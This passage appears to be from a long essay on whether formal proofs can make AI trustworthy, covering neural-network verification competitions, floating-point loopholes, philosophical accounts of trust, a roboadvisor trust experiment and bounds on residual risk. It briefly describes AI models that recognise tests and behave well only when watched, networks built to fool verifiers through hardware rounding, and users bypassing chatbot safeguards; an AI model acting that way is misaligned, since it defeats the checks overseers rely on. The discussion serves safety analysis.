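Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier has to prove the property or find an input that breaks it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting into cases. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, solved 3,108.

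The winner's results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Parameters in each network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filtering medical and "are you a robot?" questions | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image recognition with VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image recognition with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
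| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, but its results look better than they are, because some of the 18 problems about it allowed changes to only a few pixels. The winner couldn't settle 77 of the 200 problems about transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots. The organisers had removed the easy problems from that set, but the transformers had only two or three layers.

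The verifier worked well on the traffic signs. It found 36 cases where a change within the permitted range altered the network's answer, and it couldn't prove the answer stable for any sign. When nobody can prove a property of a neural network, it is often because the network doesn't have it.

A verifier's verdict is also weaker evidence than a formal proof that a small kernel has checked. One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 of the transformer properties, although it finished tenth overall. It's hard to tell whether ACT is better than its rivals at this task or gave wrong results. Under the competition's rules, a claimed proof counts as wrong only if someone finds a valid counterexample, and the organisers of these problems had mostly excluded images with known counterexamples. Across the main track, the winner had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the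 fourth-placed tool had 94. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

### From small networks to language models

Proving something about a language model's replies to every prompt is much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that only sends prompts and reads replies may have to try every prompt in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

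A verifier that reads the network's parameters doesn't have to try every input, just as nobody has to try every request to the pump. Agarwal and colleagues propose translating a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a limited number of states, which mathematicians have good tools for analysing. But the translation applies to a transformer with one layer, and it involves a table of the model's outputs for every pair of text fragments up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and fragments of up to two tokens, the table would have about 6 billion billion entries.

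Other researchers have worked on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for the first two layers' attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. The certificates cover very small changes to the numbers that represent the input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) acknowledge that verifiers don't yet scale to the full model, so they verified each layer separately.

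Researchers have studied whether people can trust explanations of what a language model is doing. These explanations often come from training a simpler stand-in for part of the model and reading the labels on the stand-in's components. In one example, the labels for a request about culturing a pathogen were about pathogens. After a slight rewording with the same meaning, the strongest labels were about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let the request through.

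Ladner and Althoff calculated guaranteed upper limits on how far the stand-in could differ from the model when someone replaces words with synonyms. They reduced the limit for one stand-in by about 90% by retraining it with verification in mind. This progress makes the idea of extracting a readable version of a network and proving things about it a little less remote. But of the 20 strongest components for a sentence, only two or three could be proved to remain among the strongest after any of the allowed changes. Part of the reason is that GPT-2 itself is sensitive to synonyms. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next token 21% of the time.

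### True certificates that miss the point

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to read the labels on syringes before loading them into a pump. A typical certificate of robustness would guarantee that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1 part in 255. But the hospital wants to know that the network reads the label correctly. If a thumb covers half the label, or someone photographs it from a different angle, the image is far outside the certified range.

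The certificate doesn't even show that the original answer was right. A network that reads "morphine" as "saline" could have a valid certificate that it will keep doing so under small changes in brightness. Researchers therefore often report the share of images for which a network is both correct and provably robust. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of networks trained to be easy to certify. One of these networks correctly classified 57% of the images in a standard collection, but was provably robust to changes of up to 8 parts in 255 on only 35% of them.

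Certificates about physical movement can be just as narrow. Some of the competition's problems test whether a network still recognises an indoor object if a robot's camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. A working robot moves its camera much further than that every second. The best verifiers proved 93 of the 100 properties in this group.

The question filters are meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot for medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network classifies the list. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence, found the smallest box that contained all their lists of numbers, and used verifiers to try to prove that the network classified every point in the box correctly. A proof covers only the points in the box. A paraphrase that the researchers didn't generate may fall outside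 it, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers. Some of the 662 counterexamples may also be points that no real sentence would produce.

Small controllers come closest to having proofs of properties that matter. In the aircraft problems, the inputs are five numbers describing two aircraft, so an engineer can state directly which advice would be dangerous. In another group of problems, a network steers a simulated drone, and the verifier tries to prove that a quantity similar to energy keeps falling, so that the drone settles down. The two leading tools solved all 80 of these problems. However, the simulation used another small network that had learned to approximate the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is good.

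### Arithmetic on a real chip

Even a certificate for the right property may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because most verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of a common neural network function that mathematically never decreases as its input grows, but sometimes decreases when a computer calculates it with 32-bit numbers.

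Rounding differences are usually tiny, but an attacker can magnify them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect what kind of computer they are running on from how it rounds. These networks can behave well in theory but badly on one kind of machine. Every verifier the researchers tested was vulnerable.

A version for the pump needs only one extra term:

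s = (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³

dose = min(requested, 10) + 400 × (1 − s)

In exact arithmetic, s is 1, so the extra term is zero and the dose limit is provable. But the standard 64-bit format for fractions can't represent 2⁵³ + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³, s becomes 0, and the patient gets an extra 400 units. If the computer reorders the sum as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, s is 1 again and the patient gets no extra dose. Large networks run on chips that add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next. The result of a test on one machine might therefore not hold on another.

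Engineers could fix this particular pump by storing doses as whole hundredths of a unit. Szász and colleagues suggest that networks similarly use arithmetic with a fixed number of decimal places, because a verifier can account for its rounding errors. Engineers could also verify the program that the chip actually runs instead of the idealised network, but software verifiers scale poorly to large networks. A robustness proof has to assume more than that the chip adds correctly, because the chip in this example follows its standard perfectly and that isn't enough.

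### Letting the network write the program

Tegmark thinks people should avoid most of these problems by not deploying their most powerful neural networks. In a talk in November 2025, he returned to the manifesto's idea of having AI rewrite what it learns as ordinary code with a proof. He now calls this "vericoding", and it still requires a person to write the specification.

In his team's tests, AI succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When people also supplied the code and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. A failure in these tests is fairly harmless, because the checker rejects the attempt and the AI can try again. The percentages therefore measure how useful the method is more than how safe it is. A success can be dangerous if the specification requires too little, because unsafe code can then pass the check.

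The figures are also a year old, and AI has since produced much harder verified programs, such as the proof checker con-leche and the compression library lean-zip. Neither gives a new success rate on Tegmark's tasks, but both suggest that writing proofs will not be the bottleneck for long. Ordinary software with a clear specification seems well suited to the method. For example, Tegmark's group was working on verifying the messaging app Signal, for which a specification can define who should be able to read a message.

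A related plan keeps the neural network but adds a verified gatekeeper to check its proposed actions. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach, using the world model, specification and verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. A gatekeeper can work even if nobody can extract what the network has learned, as long as checking an action is easier than choosing it. This is plausible for a power grid, where engineers can write down the safe range for each line.

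Vericoding depends more heavily on extraction. Tegmark observes that people can turn only a modest fraction of what they know into code. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so a superintelligence could export most of its knowledge. He supports this with a comparison to cats, which can't code at all, but gives no measurements. More capable systems will surely be able to write down more of what they know, but the fraction could still fall if they also learn much more that is hard to write down. For example, people recognise their friends' faces without being able to state the rules they use, and nobody has found a short program that does it as well as a neural network.

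Even if extraction worked perfectly, someone would still have to write the specification. People can say fairly precisely what counts as success in sorting a list, steering a rocket or keeping messages private, but they mostly judge by example when the task is recognising a tumour on a scan, translating a poem or advising someone who is frightened. An AI could turn its method for reading scans into readable code, and a theorem might then show that the code always stops and never uses more than a gigabyte of memory. Proving that the code finds tumours would require a mathematical definition of which images show one. If the hospital wants an AI to notice, from what a patient says, that the pump should be switched off, it will have to use a system whose most important property nobody knows how to state.

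## Is trust something that a proof can give?

Suppose somebody specified everything a hospital wanted from its pump and proved that the pump would do it. A nurse who knew about the proof would have an excellent reason to expect safe doses. Whether the nurse would also have a reason to *trust* the pump depends on what trust adds to expecting something to work, and philosophers have disagreed about that for forty years.

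### What trust adds to reliance

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from reliance. On Baier's account, people who trust depend on someone else's good will towards them, and accept that this person could hurt them. In one example, somebody has poisoned the food in a shop where customers may have no choice but to keep buying. They can rely on new security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish to make money, but they no longer trust the people around them as they did. Similarly, Kant's neighbours reportedly relied on his regular habits to set their clocks. If he had slept late one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he didn't keep to his routine for their sake.

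The pump's program is like Kant's routine. It has no good will towards the patient, and no proof about min(requested, 10) could show that it does. The hospital might learn something about the pump's maker from a proof, since a company that pays for one voluntarily may care about patients. But the company may only want to win a contract, and the theorem would be the same either way.

The political scientist Russell Hardin thought that self-interest was enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that trustworthy people look after your interests because they want their relationship with you to continue. This suits a hospital and its supplier. Suppose the maker could save an amount s by fitting a worse motor, the hospital would find out with probability p, and the maker would then lose future orders worth V. A purely selfish maker still fits the good motor if

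pV > s

The algebra is easy to prove, but people have to estimate p and V from experience. It's also doubtful that this is trust. The encyclopedia describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only so that he can keep daydreaming about them. He is reliable, but the women wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. *Introduction* (Dormandy, 2020), an overview of the debate, concludes that accounts based on self-interest describe mere reliance.

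Karen Jones and Richard Holton treat trust as an attitude that goes beyond prediction. In Jones's early work, someone who trusts is optimistic about another person's good will and competence, and expects that person to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. For Holton, trusting includes a readiness to feel grateful or betrayed, depending on what the other person does. A proof can't give the pump the response Jones describes, because the program commands the same dose whether or not the nurse is counting on it.

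Katherine Hawley's account is much easier to connect with proof, because it leaves motives out. For Hawley, to trust people is to believe that they have made a commitment and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. You can rely on getting the leftovers, but on a day when there aren't any, you have no right to feel betrayed unless your colleague had agreed to bring lunch for you both.

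A published specification looks a lot like a commitment. If the maker announces that its program never commands more than 10 units, a hospital can trust the maker to keep its word, and a proof is direct evidence that it has. But the maker has promised only what the specification states, much as seL4's proofs did not cover leaks through timing.

C. Thi Nguyen's account is the furthest from Baier's. For Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it while no longer asking whether it will hold, as a climber does with a rope, so people can trust objects. A proof is a good reason to stop asking whether the program will command 400 units, but it can also lead people to stop asking questions it doesn't answer. A hospital that stopped testing the motor because it had bought a "proved" pump would be trusting the whole machine when the theorem covers only the program.

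The logicians Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, in *Prior to Trust*, define trust as having evidence that an AI system's output matches the behaviour one expects. A proof can easily provide that evidence. They also describe a more demanding kind of trust, in which the output must fit what the person already believes. In their example, an image classifier with a good record labels a husky as a wolf. A layperson accepts the label, but a dog trainer doesn't, although both have the same evidence about the classifier. A nurse can likewise accept the proof of the dose limit and still stop the pump from giving 10 units to a baby.

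### Does a proof leave anything to trust?

Arguably, a successful proof would make trust unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if something guaranteed that people would come through for us, we wouldn't need to trust them. Baier took this idea further in a 1992 article quoted in ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*. She thought that only those with limited knowledge and control can trust, so an all-knowing and all-powerful God could not trust anyone.

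Checking seems to have a similar effect. Suppose you trust a friend to drive your car straight home, but secretly follow the car the whole way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests you have stopped trusting your friend.

Tegmark and Omohundro's machines would treat AI much like this friend, because they would check every program's proof, whoever wrote it. This makes sense for AI that people do not trust. Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that a hospital with a pump that can't overdose anyone would hardly miss being able to trust it. That's fair, but if the argument is right, a perfect proof would justify doing without trust rather than justify trust itself.

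However, trusting someone doesn't require ignorance. Baier herself wrote that reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence in the other person's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting the opposite. Trust is also compatible with some precautions. A parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance may still trust the teenager to drive it.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, go further and argue that trust can survive even when there is no risk of betrayal. Their example is the US motto, "In God we trust". Many believers think God cannot fail them and still call their attitude trust. A critic could answer that these believers are using the word loosely. Dormandy notes that even philosophers who think trusting people expect others not to let them down tend to hold that this expectation falls short of certainty.

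For the pump, this dispute hardly matters, because nobody is certain about a physical machine. A proof changes whom and what the hospital depends on. Once the hospital has checked the proof of the dose limit, it no longer depends on the programmer having avoided mistakes in that part of the code. It now depends on the people who chose 10 as the limit, the programmers who wrote the proof checker and the compiler, the factory that makes the motors, and whoever stops an intruder from installing a different program. Many of these are people or institutions, which can make and break commitments.

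Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, builds on this fact to argue that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people involved with it. Kelp and Simion object that a network can be unjust to some group even if everyone in it means well and every machine works. For example, well-meaning engineers might choose the pump's limit using trials that included almost no children. The proof would be valid, and each person could be honest and careful, but parents would still have a poor reason to trust the result.

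A proof also leaves room for trust wherever a system has to use judgement. Baier observes that trusting people usually means giving them some discretion over how to look after something. A babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and paints it has gone beyond that discretion, even if they meant well. A specification can set such limits, as when a verified gate caps the doses an AI chooses.

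But the AI still decides whether a patient needs 3 units tonight or 7, and the hospital depends on that judgement because it is the reason for using an AI. An engineer could remove the AI's discretion by specifying the right dose for every patient in every condition, but anyone who could write that specification would hardly need the AI. Proof therefore replaces trust for the part of the job that people can specify. For the rest, proof can make trust less risky by limiting the harm bad judgement can do.

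### Can anyone trust an AI?

All this assumes that an AI is the kind of thing people can trust. The European Commission's expert group made the same assumption when it said that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the companies behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that this assumption is a mistake.

Ryan lists five ingredients of trust. When you trust someone to do something, you are confident that they will do it, you believe they are competent to do it, and you are vulnerable if they don't. They could also betray you, and you think they are motivated by good will towards you or a sense of what they owe you. The first three ingredients can be present when people depend on an AI system. But Ryan says an AI system can't betray anyone or have the right motive, because it doesn't feel anything for the people who depend on it and nobody can hold it morally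 responsible. Some social scientists define trust without betrayal or motive, but Ryan thinks they are defining reliance.

One of Ryan's examples comes from Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a humanlike robot driver called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to a hospital, but the robot won't drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming didn't allow it to do anything else.

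If Ryan is right, a proof changes nothing about trust in the proper sense. It can show that a pump is extremely reliable, but a pump has no motives, however reliable it is. A proof may even move a system further from trust, since a machine that provably can't do otherwise can't betray anyone. The necessity claim would also be pointless, because AI systems would be unsuitable for trust with or without a proof.

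Ryan also has the practical worry that calling AI "trustworthy" lets its makers avoid responsibility. It would be absurd for a car company to refuse blame for a crash because the car made its own decision. The worry is reasonable, and proofs could add to it if a company answered complaints by pointing to a theorem. But people call bridges trustworthy and still sue the builder when one falls, so the word alone doesn't free anyone from responsibility.

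The claim that AI lacks the right motives is harder to answer. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, which does specific tasks, because more general systems were still speculative in 2020. Today's AI agents do a far wider range of work, and "it only follows its programming" is a poor description of a system whose developers often can't explain its behaviour. But a system can do many things without caring about anyone. Jones, whose account Ryan draws on, left open the possibility of trusting AI when she wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Somebody would have to define good will mathematically before a proof could settle whether an AI has it.

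Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, shares Ryan's conclusion but thinks that critics of trust in AI have left themselves open to counterarguments. One is that some people feel trust towards AI. This shows little about whether their trust is appropriate, since gamblers also have feelings about dice. Another is that people trust animals and institutions, which aren't human either. Institutions are the better example, because people speak of a hospital betraying them even though it has no feelings. Ryan answers that trusting an organisation means trusting its people or the commitments it has made. People who use eBay, for instance, can trust the company but only rely on its algorithms.

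### Trustworthy at what?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) argue that the usual accounts of trustworthiness focus too much on humans. They propose that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. A heart ought to pump blood even though it has no will or character, and a diagnostic AI ought to find tumours in the same sense.

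A manufactured thing can have two kinds of function. Its design function is what its designer meant it to do. Its etiological function is what things of its kind have done in the past that explains why people keep making them. Cutting is a knife's function in both senses. When the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function. They imagine a cancer-detecting AI whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest, most ordinary tumours. It works as designed, but it isn't very trustworthy, because such systems exist to find tumours.

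On this account, a proof can be direct evidence of trustworthiness. If part of a pump's function is to keep doses to 10 units or less, a proof that its program never commands more is evidence that the pump is disposed to do what it should. But the designer usually writes the specification, so an engineer could prove that the cancer-detecting AI meets its specification even though it misses the tumours.

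The account is less useful for AI of an entirely new kind. Such a system has no predecessors whose success could give it an etiological function, so its only obligations come from its designer's intentions. If the designer forgot something, no history can correct the omission. This situation worries Tegmark and Omohundro most.

J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised a different problem in a journal symposium about the proposal. YouTube's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching. It might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and it seems odd to call such a system trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but that this doesn't make it trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories. They compare it to someone who is trustworthy as a gang member because they promptly carry out murders.

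This is consistent, but it separates trustworthiness from the question viewers care about. If YouTube could prove that its system kept people watching for as long as possible, the proof would be excellent evidence of trustworthiness in Kelp and Simion's sense, but it would give viewers no reason to trust the recommendations, and perhaps a reason to turn them off. A proof can support a *user's* trust only if the proved property is something the user wants.

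Kelp and Simion also question Ryan's assumption that AI can't betray anyone. They connect betrayal with expecting something *of* someone, which Dormandy distinguishes from expecting *that* they will do it. You might expect that your partner will wash the dishes because they usually do, or expect it of them because it's their turn. Kelp and Simion argue that an AI's function determines how it ought to behave, so people can expect things of it and feel betrayed if it fails. But a watch also ought to keep time, and few people feel betrayed by a slow one. Kelp and Simion reply that if artefacts can't betray us, then trust can't require the possibility of betrayal, because people often talk about trusting their own car and not their neighbour's rusty one.

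This last argument seems right about ordinary speech, and it considerably weakens Ryan's. Ryan has good reasons to distinguish a friend's loyalty from a car's reliability, but a hospital that asks whether it can trust a pump wants to know whether to depend on it for a certain job. The hospital can answer that question even if philosophers disagree about whether pumps can betray people.

### Telling people about a proof

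Kelp and Simion have a practical reason for wanting an account of trust that allows for trust in AI. If an AI system diagnoses some cancers better than doctors do, patients who don't trust it may refuse to use it and come to harm. That raises the question of whether a proof would make people more willing to use such a system.

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with financial advice. The researchers asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an online bank's adviser invest. They randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers. Three were versions of an AI called FinBot: one with no information about quality checks, one with a certificate from TÜV (a German organisation best known for inspecting cars), and one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The fourth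 was a certified human.

| Adviser | People | Average trust (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI, no information | 129 | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 130 | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 133 | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Tausch and colleagues had predicted that trust would be highest for the verified AI. Trust in it was slightly lower than in the AI with no information, although differences this small could easily be due to chance. The kind of quality check explained about 0.3% of the variation in trust among the three AI groups.

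The paper's title asks whether verification might be "decisive" for how much people invest, because the median was €15,000 higher for the verified AI than for the other two. The evidence is weak. The average was only about €4,300 higher than for the AI that had no quality check, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation, and the data are compatible with anything from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more. Many people chose round numbers such as 50,000 or 80,000, so a few different answers could change the median a lot. Two statistical tests, one of them suited to such uneven data, found no significant difference between the three AI groups.

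Verification did have one clear effect, which was to make people feel they understood the adviser better. Those who were told about the proof rated their understanding of how the adviser worked and what it could do at 3.30 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.95 for those who weren't told about any quality check. Nobody tested whether they actually understood it better, and a short notice about a proof contains very little about how an AI picks investments.

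The researchers then told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher among those told of a gain, even though the researchers had named market conditions as part of the reason for the result.

The study has important limits. The money was imaginary, so nobody had anything to lose, and the materials didn't explain formal verification at length. Tausch and colleagues plan a version with real incentives and a fuller explanation. They also cite an earlier study, by a team that included Wischnewski, in which a seal guaranteeing a mathematical proof didn't increase trust either.

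### Causes and reasons

People paid more attention to the investment result than to the proof, which worries Tausch and colleagues because luck affects results. They are right that people overreacted to the result. Suppose a good adviser makes money in 80% of five-year periods and a bad one in 70%. If you start out thinking an adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, a gain should raise your confidence that it's good from 50% to only about 53%, and a loss should lower it to 40%.

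It's less clear that the participants were wrong to ignore the proof. The paper gives an example of what such a proof could establish, where x is a client's answers and f(x) is the portfolio that the AI recommends:

∀x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x)) ∧ RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x))

The property guarantees that cautious clients always get low-risk portfolios, while adventurous clients may get riskier ones. This is useful to know, but an adviser that put every cautious client into the same terrible low-risk fund would satisfy it. The researchers also described the same mix of investments, including cryptocurrencies, to every participant, so a cautious participant who had just told FinBot their preferences might reasonably have questioned the proof's value.

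An experiment like this one measures what makes people trust a system, not what gives them good reason to. Nurses may refuse to use a pump even after an expert proves it safe, though the proof justifies trusting it. Customers may also see the word "verified" and trust a system without good reason because they assume the theorem covers more than it does. So the finding that proofs don't sway customers is not evidence against the sufficiency claim, and the opposite finding would not have been evidence for it.

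The experiment does show how most people would learn about a proof that is supposed to make them trust an AI. The participants saw only a notice on the website of a bank that wanted their money. They did not see a theorem, run a checker or read a list of assumptions. A real customer could have good reason to believe the notice only if they had good reason to trust the bank or somebody who had checked its claim, since a dishonest bank could put up the same notice without proving anything.

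## Can trust be well founded without a proof?

A patient may have good reasons to trust a surgeon without a proof that the surgeon won't make a mistake. The surgeon has passed exams, spent years operating under supervision and built a record that colleagues can examine, and a careless surgeon can lose a licence or a lawsuit. If such reasons are ever good enough, the necessity claim is false as a general claim about trust, and its defenders have to explain why AI is different.

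### Medicines, aircraft and bridges

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI policy to become more like biotech policy, in which a company must "prove" to FDA experts that a new drug meets safety standards. The comparison is awkward for their own view, because drug companies do this with clinical trials, which are statistical. By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the drug could still cause it in one person in 1,000. Regulators accept this uncertainty and keep monitoring the drug after it goes on sale.

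One difference Tegmark and Omohundro mention is that chips would enforce the AI rules automatically by refusing to run code without a proof. A chip can check a proof but can't judge a clinical trial. The comparison therefore supports making developers show that their products are safe, but not the idea that only a theorem can show it.

Medicines also resemble AI in that doctors often don't know how they work. Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* discusses a 2019 article by London, who described medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Randomised trials can test a treatment without explaining its mechanism, by comparing people who receive it with people who don't. Researchers have run the same kind of trial on AI. In one, 80,033 women having breast screening were randomly assigned to have their scans read either by two people or by one person working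 with an AI. In the first results, cancer detection rates were similar in both groups, and staff had much less work in the AI group.

A trial is good evidence only about conditions like those of the trial. Tate's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021) describes AI systems that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary clinics. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Trial results can also go out of date. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of an AI that learned to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms such as a lost sense of smell, and would become less accurate as the virus mutated and those symptoms became rarer.

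Aircraft are a harder case, because no feasible test can show in advance that a plane meets the aviation standard. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that planes are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Testing whether an engine can withstand a bird strike is one of many steps in that development.

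This sort of understanding has made bridges much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They use this history to argue that AI needs theory as well as tests, and it does support that. But civil engineers got most of the improvement from physics, measurements and safety margins, without a computer-checked formal proof for each bridge.

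### Why AI might be different

A defender of the necessity claim can reply that ordinary evidence works for surgeons, planes and medicines because they share features that the most worrying AI systems lack.

Any one surgeon can do only limited harm, since a surgeon operates on one patient at a time, but a million copies of an AI model can make the same mistake on the same day. AI models also change faster than medicines. Next year's tablets will contain the same molecule that the company tested, but an AI developer may have replaced its model twice by then.

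A drug can't detect that it is in a trial, but some AI models can recognise tests. A surgeon also knows when somebody is watching and could conceal bad intentions, but the surgeon's colleagues have a lifetime's experience of judging people, and nobody has comparable experience with AI. Finally, regulators can withdraw a harmful drug to protect people it has not yet hurt, but no correction would be possible after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

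Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar case. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, and suggest that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is too generous, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of passing the test. More importantly, they point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and the car's record would then no longer apply.

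Some AI uses share the features of medicines. A breast-screening AI judges an image that a person also looks at, and the hospital can switch the AI off. If the maker also leaves it unchanged after the trial, the trial is good evidence. An AI that reads syringe labels before a nurse checks them is similar. A public chatbot is a mixed case, because most of its mistakes are recoverable but many of its users try to make it misbehave. An agent that writes and runs its own code on a company's network has almost none of these features.

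For systems at Level 3 or above on Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, Dalrymple and colleagues expect strong guarantees to need a world model as well as empirical tests. Level 3 covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously.

This reply supports a narrower claim, that proof is necessary for trusting powerful systems that change quickly, may face or be adversaries, and could do irreversible harm. It shows that ordinary evidence is weak for such systems, but it can't show that a suitable proof is available. If neither is good enough, it is reasonable to conclude that nobody should trust these systems yet.

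### Trusting the process

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, try to explain how a person can be justified in believing the result of a computer simulation, which goes through too many steps for anyone to check. They build on Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable coffee machine. If it makes you a good espresso today, it will probably make you a good one tomorrow, which you couldn't expect from a bad machine that happened to make one good cup.

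Computational reliabilism applies this to computers. A person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computation produced it, even if nobody can see inside. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a computation is reliable:

- Verification checks that the program correctly implements the mathematical model, and validation compares its results with the world.
- Robustness analysis checks whether very different models agree. In their example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic, one that represents individual Italians and another based on populations in the cells of a grid.
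- A history of successes and failures shows how well similar methods have worked before.
- Expert knowledge also counts, although Durán and Formanek consider it fairly weak by itself.

Formal methods are a form of verification, so a proof is one of several kinds of evidence for reliability. Durán and Formanek also require people to have reasons to think the evidence is itself reliable. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends, and anyone who relies on a proof checker has the same problem.

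Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency*, and others have tried to repair it. Schmidt and Blatt argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026) that reliability depends on the user as well as the machine. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a beginner may conclude that a door is certainly ahead, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

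Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required reliability rises with the stakes. Suppose you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays. That is a good enough reason to put off paying in a cheque if the worst outcome is a small fine, but you would need to confirm the opening hours if a delay would be disastrous. Since most users can't assess an AI system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers who know its main design choices. They cite Alvarado (2024), *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, for the point that people need to know something about a system's inner workings to understand what errors it might make.

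The theory explains the breast-screening AI well, but it is less helpful with a system that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Such a system is unreliable, so beliefs based on it aren't justified. But its users might see a spotless record, agreement between similar models and expert approval, and so think their beliefs were justified. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that adversarial attacks cause problems for all four sources. A proof would help here if it covered the system's behaviour whether or not anyone was watching.

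### Adding up the doubts

If a proof is one kind of evidence, people need a way to weigh it. Suppose an AI chooses doses on a ward, and somebody has proved that the chance of an overdose in the next year is at most b. The proof assumes that the specification captures what counts as an overdose, that the world model is right, that the checker didn't accept a false proof, and that the hardware works as described. Let s, w, c and h be the chances that each of these assumptions, in that order, is wrong. Then

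chance of an overdose ≤ s + w + c + h + b

The chance that at least one of the four assumptions is wrong is at most s + w + c + h, and the chance that all four are right and an overdose still happens is at most b. The total chance of an overdose is therefore at most s + w + c + h + b. This holds even if the faults are related, for example because the same tired engineer wrote both the specification and the world model.

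Here is an example with made-up but plausible figures:

| Source of doubt | Chance |
|---|---:|
| The world model is wrong | 5% |
| The specification is wrong | 1% |
| The hardware doesn't match its description | 0.1% |
| The checker accepted a false proof | 0.0001% |
| Proved bound | 0.0000001% |
| **Total** | **6.1001001%** |

The doubt about the world model is 50 million times as large as the proved bound of one in a billion. Even a proof that overdoses were impossible would reduce the total only to 6.1001%. The engineers would do much better to check the world model.

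The total is an upper limit, and the real risk may be far lower, because a wrong model needn't lead to an overdose. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

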